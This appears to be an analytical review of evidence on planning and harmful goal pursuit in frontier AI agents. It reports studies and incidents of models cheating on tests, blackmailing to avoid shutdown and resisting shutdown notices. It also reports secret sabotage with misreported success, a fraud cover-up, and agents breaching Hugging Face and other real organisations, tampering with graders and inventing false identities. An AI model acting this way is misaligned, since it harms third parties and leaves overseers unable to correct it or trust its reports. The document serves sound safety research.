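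According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

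A time horizon is also different from a planning horizon. An agent could finish a 12-hour programming job by fixing one bug after another, without considering outcomes more than a few steps ahead. The theorem by Richens and colleagues suggests at most that such an agent has a world model.

Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find a system's limit, METR needs tasks that the system fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest.

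METR now considers any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Only 5 of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. Shorter estimates look more reliable, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error.

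The measured horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen to define it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the older set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. A logistic curve drawn through those two points, using the logarithm of task length, implies that the model would succeed 90% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes, and 43% of the time on tasks of 8 hours. A programmer can rerun a failed job, but a system might not get another attempt at something people would stop if they noticed it.

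METR's tasks also leave out much of what would make such a plan difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work: a computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks punish a single mistake. A plan to deceive or outmanoeuvre people would involve other agents, and a single mistake could ruin it.

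Companies' records of their own work suggest shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that real-world ability is well below METR's curve and growing more slowly. He is probably right about the level, but success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is still fast.

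METR has responded to the strain on its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented new evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

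### Signs of planning inside a model

A long time horizon shows that a language model can complete long tasks, but researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to find out whether it plans ahead. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 with rhyming verse. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the model had written the first word of the second line, which suggests that it was considering the rhyme in advance rather than looking for one only when it reached the end of the line.

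When the researchers then suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended sensibly in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green". So the model's representation of a possible ending helped determine the words before it, much as a planner works back from a goal to the next step.

This meets Ngo and colleagues' definition of planning, at least on a small scale. But the planned outcome was part of the text and only a few words away, so the experiment can't show whether the same kind of process works over hours or for events in the world. Anthropic has since developed Natural Language Autoencoders, a method that puts a model's internal activity into words, and according to The Jerusalem Post the company has used it to investigate why models misbehave.

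Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and it often reads like planning, with options, predictions and a choice. This reasoning is an easier but less reliable source of evidence, because it may not match what actually determines the model's behaviour. The experiments below therefore mostly test how a model's behaviour changes when the situation changes.

### Cheating on a test

Programs exploited faults in their scoring long before language models could do it. In 2016, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. It found this trick by trial and error, so it may have acted as if it were planning without actually doing so.

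Language models can cheat on a task the first time they see it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, the model found hidden material that revealed what the test required. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating attempts are treated, and that METR trusts neither figure.

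This is a clear case of a capable system using means that its developers and testers didn't want. It isn't quite a clear case of ruthlessness, because METR notes that the instructions in a test can also affect how often a model cheats. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so obvious, since more serious problems would probably be visible too. It added that it might worry *more* about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. (OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post.)

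### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would deliberately harm a person. Each model had a job at a fictional company and access to its emails. The model could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The researchers recorded whether it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

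Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, some models let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. The researchers built these scenarios to make harmful action tempting, so the rates don't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone at a real company.

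The most informative part of the study is a control condition in which the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have exactly the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some of their written reasoning contained the argument that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Other reasoning included doubts that the new system really had the same priorities, or a made-up rule that allowed the model to protect itself. The researchers suspected a combination of causes.

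That result fits poorly with the instrumental argument. Bostrom expects software agents to give more weight to preserving their goals than to the survival of a particular copy, and the models' goals were not under threat in this experiment. A good planner would have had nothing to gain from blackmail if it believed the emails. Either the models didn't believe them, or they valued their own survival for its own sake, or something other than means-end planning produced much of the behaviour.

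The role that a model takes on may affect which means it chooses. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in the blackmail scenario and changed only the instructions that told the model who it was. The model resorted to blackmail in 65% of runs without an assigned role and in 11% when it was given the role of a "principal". In a version about bribery, combining the "principal" and "mother" roles reduced the rate from 36% to 8%. The supervisor's secret was just as useful for avoiding shutdown whatever the model's role, so a system that ranked its options only by whether it survived would have had no reason to change its behaviour.

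Anthropic has come to a similar view of its own models. It now thinks that such behaviour came largely from pretraining on human text, and that later training failed to discourage it rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat that involved no tool use. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to fix the problem, and Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

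Other researchers have also found that newer models behave better in the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on models from several companies to test whether a new way of prompting would reduce harm, and found no harm to reduce. Every model clearly refused to send confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or gave answers that broke off while they seemed to be refusing. But these scenarios had been public for about a year, so models may have learned to recognise them. The researchers call for harder, less widely known scenarios.

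### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down (described in Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems, requesting each one in turn. Partway through, they received a notice that the next request would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

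Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. When Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it resisted in 2%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the models were simply unsure which instruction mattered more. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version of it. They also used a stricter standard, under which anything except immediately accepting the shutdown counted as a failure.

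| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| It should shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The instructions that gave shutdown priority also removed all resistance from o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. All three models complied when the request came after they had finished the maths, so they weren't avoiding shutdown in general. When Gemini did not comply, its written reasoning often raised the possibility that the notice was part of the puzzle.

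This is strong evidence against a survival instinct in these models. But Russell's coffee robot has no such instinct either, and the models in the first version of the test seem to have kept working for much the same reason, to finish the task. The results therefore support part of the instrumental argument, since an ordinary task was enough to produce resistance. They also show that one sentence could act as an effective side constraint.

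The remaining dispute is about how much that sentence would help. One of the DeepMind researchers argued in an online discussion that if developers can state a system's limits in plain language and the system obeys them, the worst kinds of instrumental behaviour become much easier to prevent. A critic replied that people can write such a sentence only for behaviour they have thought of. This is the nearest-unblocked-route problem again, and the experiment can't settle the dispute because it tested only one forbidden outcome.

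Thorstad thinks the shutdown tests give little reason to fear a catastrophe, because the models could do no serious harm, Palisade studied only one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions reduced it. He suggests that the results for the other 12 models might count against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs in which Palisade told the models to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted as much as Grok 4, and real users will often forget to mention shutdown.

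Models sometimes protect other models too. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study of this behaviour, which the researchers call *peer preservation*. It became more common when the models knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which people protect their relatives and even strangers. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents as a possible explanation. Keeping another model running may not help complete a task, so the coffee robot's reasoning doesn't obviously explain this behaviour, which looks more like imitation than means-end planning.

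### New scenarios for 2026 models

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, the team at a fictional AI project plans to remove a model's internal representations of its own states. The AI agent that does much of the project's work has objected that this could take away the model's ability to withdraw consent, but the project leader has told the agent that the decision is final. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and another AI model classified the results.

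Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of these it did so secretly. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, its colleagues would notice and restart it, so it should "intervene subtly". It made the training ineffective, reported success and left out what it had done. When the project leader asked detailed questions, it confessed that it had actively hidden its actions "to avoid detection".

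Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, but all of them sometimes interfered openly, by stopping or changing the work and telling the team. Across all 12 models, open interference happened in 88 of the 240 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in 13 of its 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2 of 20.

Twenty runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. By the method Lynch and colleagues use, 11 secret interventions in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 34% to 74%, and none in 20 with a rate as high as 16%. They also developed the scenario largely by testing Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they didn't find the version of the scenario that would elicit the behavior.

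The models may also have realised that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more often than any other model. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. That difference is too small to show that suspecting a test affected its behaviour, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

A scenario about fraud shows that a model may also use harmful means to reach a goal its user gives it. A fictional company founder is closing his business and has paid himself $35,000. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and removed the payment from a record when the founder asked. It refused only when he asked it to invent the board's approval. In another run, it acted against the founder by passing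 information to the lawyer and later warning the investors after he told it to stop. A more obedient model would not have warned the investors, but it would still have helped with the cover-up.

### Goal, role or misunderstanding

Three main explanations could account for the harmful behaviour in these experiments. A model may pursue a goal and choose harmful means because they work. It may play a role that the prompt suggests, such as a cornered machine from science fiction. Or it may misunderstand what people want from it. Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change the test.

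| Change to the test | The model is pursuing a goal | The model is playing a role | The model misunderstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful act no longer helps | Harm stops | Harm continues | Harm usually stops |
| A clear rule forbids the act | Harm may continue | Harm may continue | Harm stops |

The best control therefore combines both changes. Researchers should state a clear rule in every run, check that the model understands it, and vary only whether breaking the rule would help. If the model breaks the rule only when this helps, it is probably pursuing a goal. If it breaks the rule equally often either way, the story is probably prompting it to play a role.

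In the maths test, resistance disappeared when shutdown came after the task, which rules out the explanation that the models were playing a fixed role of a machine that refuses to die. Resistance also disappeared under a clear rule, so misunderstanding is the best explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it resisted two thirds of the time under an instruction that most people would consider clear.

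The blackmail results favour the explanation that the models were role-playing. Most models still blackmailed when the replacement would have had the same goals, and a change of role greatly reduced the rate of blackmail. However, the models still faced replacement in the same-goals control, so a model that valued its own survival would also have blackmailed.

Misunderstanding can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's secret sabotage. The model knew that the decision was final, and a system that thinks it is doing what people want has no reason to hide its actions. The model also compared the predicted results of acting openly and acting secretly in its reasoning, as a planner would. But the scenario had given it a history of objecting to the project, so it may have been playing the role of a principled dissenter. To test this, researchers could keep the whole history but tell the model that the team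 would discard the run's results anyway. A model pursuing its goal would then have no reason to sabotage the run.

A model can also plan while playing a role. The role may give it a goal that it then has to plan how to reach, just as an actor improvising a thief has to work out how to steal the jewels. The claim that planning makes misaligned goals dangerous depends less on where a goal came from than on whether the model keeps it, because a goal that disappears when somebody changes one line of the prompt is much easier to correct than one that persists across tasks.

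### Whether more capable systems fail more consistently

A system that pursues a wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI systems do this by running a model many times on the same task and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and *variance* measures how much its results differ from one another. Suppose a user tells an assistant to order 100 chairs, and it orders 110, 110, 130 and 130 in four runs. The average is 120, so the bias is 20 and its square is 400. Each order is 10 away from the average, so the variance is 100. The total error is 500, of which variance makes up 20%. Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*.

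A better assistant orders 96, 96, 114 and 114. Its average is 105, so its squared bias is 25, and its variance is 81. The total error has fallen from 500 to 106, but error-incoherence has risen to 76%. The new assistant is more consistent than the old one in absolute terms, but it counts as less coherent because its bias has fallen much more than its variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. For multiple-choice questions, they divided errors in a similar way, using probabilities. In every setting, errors became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer runs were also less coherent than shorter runs on the same question, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't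 just due to hard questions needing more thought.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of small ones, but on the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

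Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. If they are right, even a system with a misaligned goal may be too erratic to carry out a long plan. Variance tends to build up as a system acts, but a developer can reduce it by averaging many attempts. In the chair example, averaging nine independent orders would reduce the variance from 81 to 9 but leave the squared bias at 25. In the real world, though, a system often can't take back its actions and try again.

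The study's authors acknowledge an important limit. The tasks had clear right answers, and the authors believe that the models' training had aimed at those answers. If developers train a system towards the wrong target, they expect the resulting bias to make up a growing share of its error as it improves. This is the case that worries Wiener, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The study is much weaker evidence about how models fail when they have a wrong goal than when they have roughly the right one.

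A system that varies its means can also seem less consistent in its ends than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the fictional project in 19 of 20 runs, but it used several methods of sabotage, so its behaviour might look erratic to someone who compared only the methods. If we score each run as 1 when the model interferes and 0 when it doesn't, the right result is 0 and the average is p, the proportion of runs with interference. The squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), which add up to p. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of that total, is therefore 1 − p. It is 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 90% for Claude Opus 4.7, which interfered twice.

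Rare misbehaviour always counts as incoherent by this measure, however carefully the model plans it. A model that sabotaged one project in 1,000 would have an error-incoherence of 99.9%, even if it carried out each sabotage perfectly.

The other experiments also don't show a simple relationship between capability and harmful means. The most capable models in Palisade's test resisted shutdown most, but later Claude models stopped blackmailing people in the published scenario. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. Companies change their training from one version to the next, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability.

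*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares saved versions of the open model OLMo-3 from different stages of its training, which later includes reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. It uses InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks in six groups based on the classic instrumental goals. An AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the *instrumental rate* is the share of answers that count as instrumental, using a cut-off of 0.5. One task changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so a small rise between two stages of training could come from two or three answers, or from inconsistent scoring by the judge.

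## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking security tests broke into the computers of real organisations. Researchers could not change the scenario and rerun these events to check whether the agents were playing a role, as they can with a constructed test. But nobody had designed the events to tempt the agents, so the break-ins are evidence of what agents do when they have a hard task, plenty of time and a real way out of the test environment.

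### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. The agents were told that any other method would fail. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access.

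Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave notes for one another in an internal service for installing software. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.) Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

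Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to defeat this check, although OpenAI was not running one.

The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and tamper with the grading. They turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to help. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.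 They also copied private data and code. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they still had no general way to fool the scorer.

Mistakes at OpenAI made the attack possible. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were passing notes and moving through the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software service. They repaired the service and resumed testing two days later, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood why the notes mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI didn't link its own agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

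### The agents' stated reasons

Wijk and colleagues used AI systems to label the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack during its busiest period. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
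| Explore and see what turned up | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer or see its code, and about 30% to find solutions or records. This differs from earlier accounts. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. The accounts overlap, because a record of another attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scorer. But an agent that looks up a solution may still intend to do the task, whereas one that studies how to deceive the scorer wants to pass whether or not it does the task.

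In some of the written reasoning, agents weigh options as a planner would. One agent prepared a risky experiment on the scorer but abandoned it after estimating that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and that the risk might be above 20%. Other agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs. One of these had plenty of time left but believed it had already spoiled its chances by seeing the flag. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

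Many agents helped others even after their own chance had gone, which a planner that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. They also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and the investigators noticed no free-riding. Perhaps the agents gave some weight to one another's success, or their training in collaboration had made helping a habit.

The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One justified it by writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen login details. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset from a hacked system. Another forbade it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied.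 The agents had something like side constraints, but these rarely changed what they did, and the group that wouldn't send a deceptive email was still willing to break into servers. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that had tried to alert a human, though between three and six had considered it.

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying their records to deceive the automated scorer, and about 7% ran small tests of a way to do it. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, though some agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to the malicious files they left at Hugging Face.

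### Three organisations breached by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The assigned goal was again to find a flag, this time hidden in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests.

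In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It broke in, took login details and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never made it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package, which it expected the fictional company to install. To publish it, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. This is backward chaining, as in the example of the chess player who wants milk. When the model failed to get the money, it found a different email provider. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package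 on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. This conclusion also allowed it to continue, though a single run can't show whether that influenced its reasoning.

In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic says the pattern across the three incidents is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but cautions that the situations differed and were not a controlled comparison.

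Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models had a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. The faulty setup explains more here than it does at OpenAI, because none of the models had to break out of its test environment, and a model that thinks everything it can reach is fictional has little reason to hold back. But the absence of a private goal is limited reassurance, since Russell's coffee robot is dangerous without one. Anthropic also says that the models that recognised a real system and kept going assumed it was part of the challenge, but it reports that reasoning in only two of Opus 4.7's four runs.

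### False identities in a British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents had to solve a challenge, such as finding protected data, inside a simulated company network. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

The most serious incident was an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent, running on Mythos 5, researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

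Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the agent's persistence in trying to complete the task. The setup also contributed, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' security filters, and not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

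Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The evidence for a difference between the two models is weaker than these percentages suggest, because the runs weren't independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

### Planning, habit or weak security

Many people in computer security see the Hugging Face case as a failure of containment and incident response. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and the warning signs the company missed. Weak controls explain how the agents got out, and better ones would probably have prevented the intrusion, but this doesn't explain why the agents were trying to get out.

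OpenAI attributes these actions largely to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which strengthened the behaviour. In another task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page didn't allow this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI found that such unauthorised probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had been leaving one another notes in training since May, so the research model may have used the message board in July largely out of habit.

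Habit doesn't explain everything the agents did. They found previously unknown flaws in other organisations' software and divided the work among hundreds of agents, which a system that only repeated what had earned rewards before could hardly have done. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined in, often without much deliberation. Some of this looks more like following a crowd than choosing actions to achieve a goal.

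The best evidence for planning comes from comparing tasks. Only 22% of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other. One would expect this if agents turn to forbidden means when the permitted ones fail. But an agent with an impossible task also has more time to explore, and OpenAI found that agents it allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

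The planning and habit explanations are compatible. The research model may have learned in training to pass by whatever route worked, and may then have used its ability to plan to find routes that its training had never included. A reader of a post by Cotra, crossposted from the blog Planned Obsolescence, similarly suggested that the system might simply be trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator might be useful ways to do so. In the post, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot.

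OpenAI could test how much of the attack was planning by repeating the experiment in a secure copy of the environment and telling half of the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. Those agents might still cheat, but if they were planning, they would submit the computed flag immediately and have no further use for Hugging Face. If they kept attacking other systems, habit would be the better explanation.

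In OpenAI's preliminary tests after the incident, agents with the instructions and software that its customers use compromised outside systems less than 1% as often as agents with the simpler research instructions. As in the shutdown tests, telling the agents to stay within bounds seems to have helped a lot. However, a low rate may not be enough when a company runs thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting such an attack, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86%. If the agents share a message board, hundreds of others can then use what one agent discovers.

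### The limits of incident reports

None of these cases had a control group, so even simple percentages are hard to interpret. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers made up at most 3.5% of them, but they made up over 90% of the message board's established members. Neither percentage measures how often an agent would attack given the chance, because the first includes many agents that never found the board and the second covers mostly agents that had already looked for a way to cheat. Anthropic's six runs amount to about 1 in 23,500, but nobody has reported how many of the other runs came across a real system and left it alone.

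The public hears only about incidents that someone detects and discloses. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it had been able to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. There may well be other incidents that nobody has found. However, Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the disclosed incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful products.

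The independent investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They had six days on site and far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying.

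Their agreement with OpenAI also left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover both and could take weeks or months.

In all three cases, somebody had asked the agents to break into something and had switched off the usual safeguards. An agent doing ordinary office work isn't asked to break in, and its safeguards are usually on. But some of the earliest behaviour OpenAI traced occurred during tasks unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet couldn't open the documents it needed, so it tried to get around the network controls. Four days later, another agent couldn't find a file about proteins and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

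## What limiting a system's planning does to the danger

OpenAI once rewarded an agent for recreating a piece of software, and the reward also reinforced the break-in the agent had used to get its copy. Some researchers would deal with such cases by limiting planning, so that a system never searches for forbidden ways to reach its goal or never learns that they earn reward. These proposals also offer a way to test whether skill at planning makes a misaligned goal dangerous. If it does, restricting the planning without changing the goal should reduce the harm, though it would probably also make the system less useful.

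### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system that tries to do well without trying to do as well as possible. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), announcing her work, gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would make whatever trade it expected to earn most. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution*, which describes the actions some ordinary source, such as human traders, would take and how often. It ranks those actions by expected profit, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with each action's chance proportional to how common it is in the base distribution. With q = 1, it behaves just like the traders. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser limited to trades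 that a person might conceivably make.

Suppose that ordinary behaviour produces action a with probability D(a), and that the action does harm h(a), which is never negative. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1 again, it divides each by q, so it picks a kept action with probability D(a)/q and any other action with probability zero. No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. If Q(a) stands for the quantilizer's probabilities, its expected harm is

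Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a),

which is 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour has a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's chance is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful, whereas a list of forbidden actions protects people only from the ones its authors thought of.

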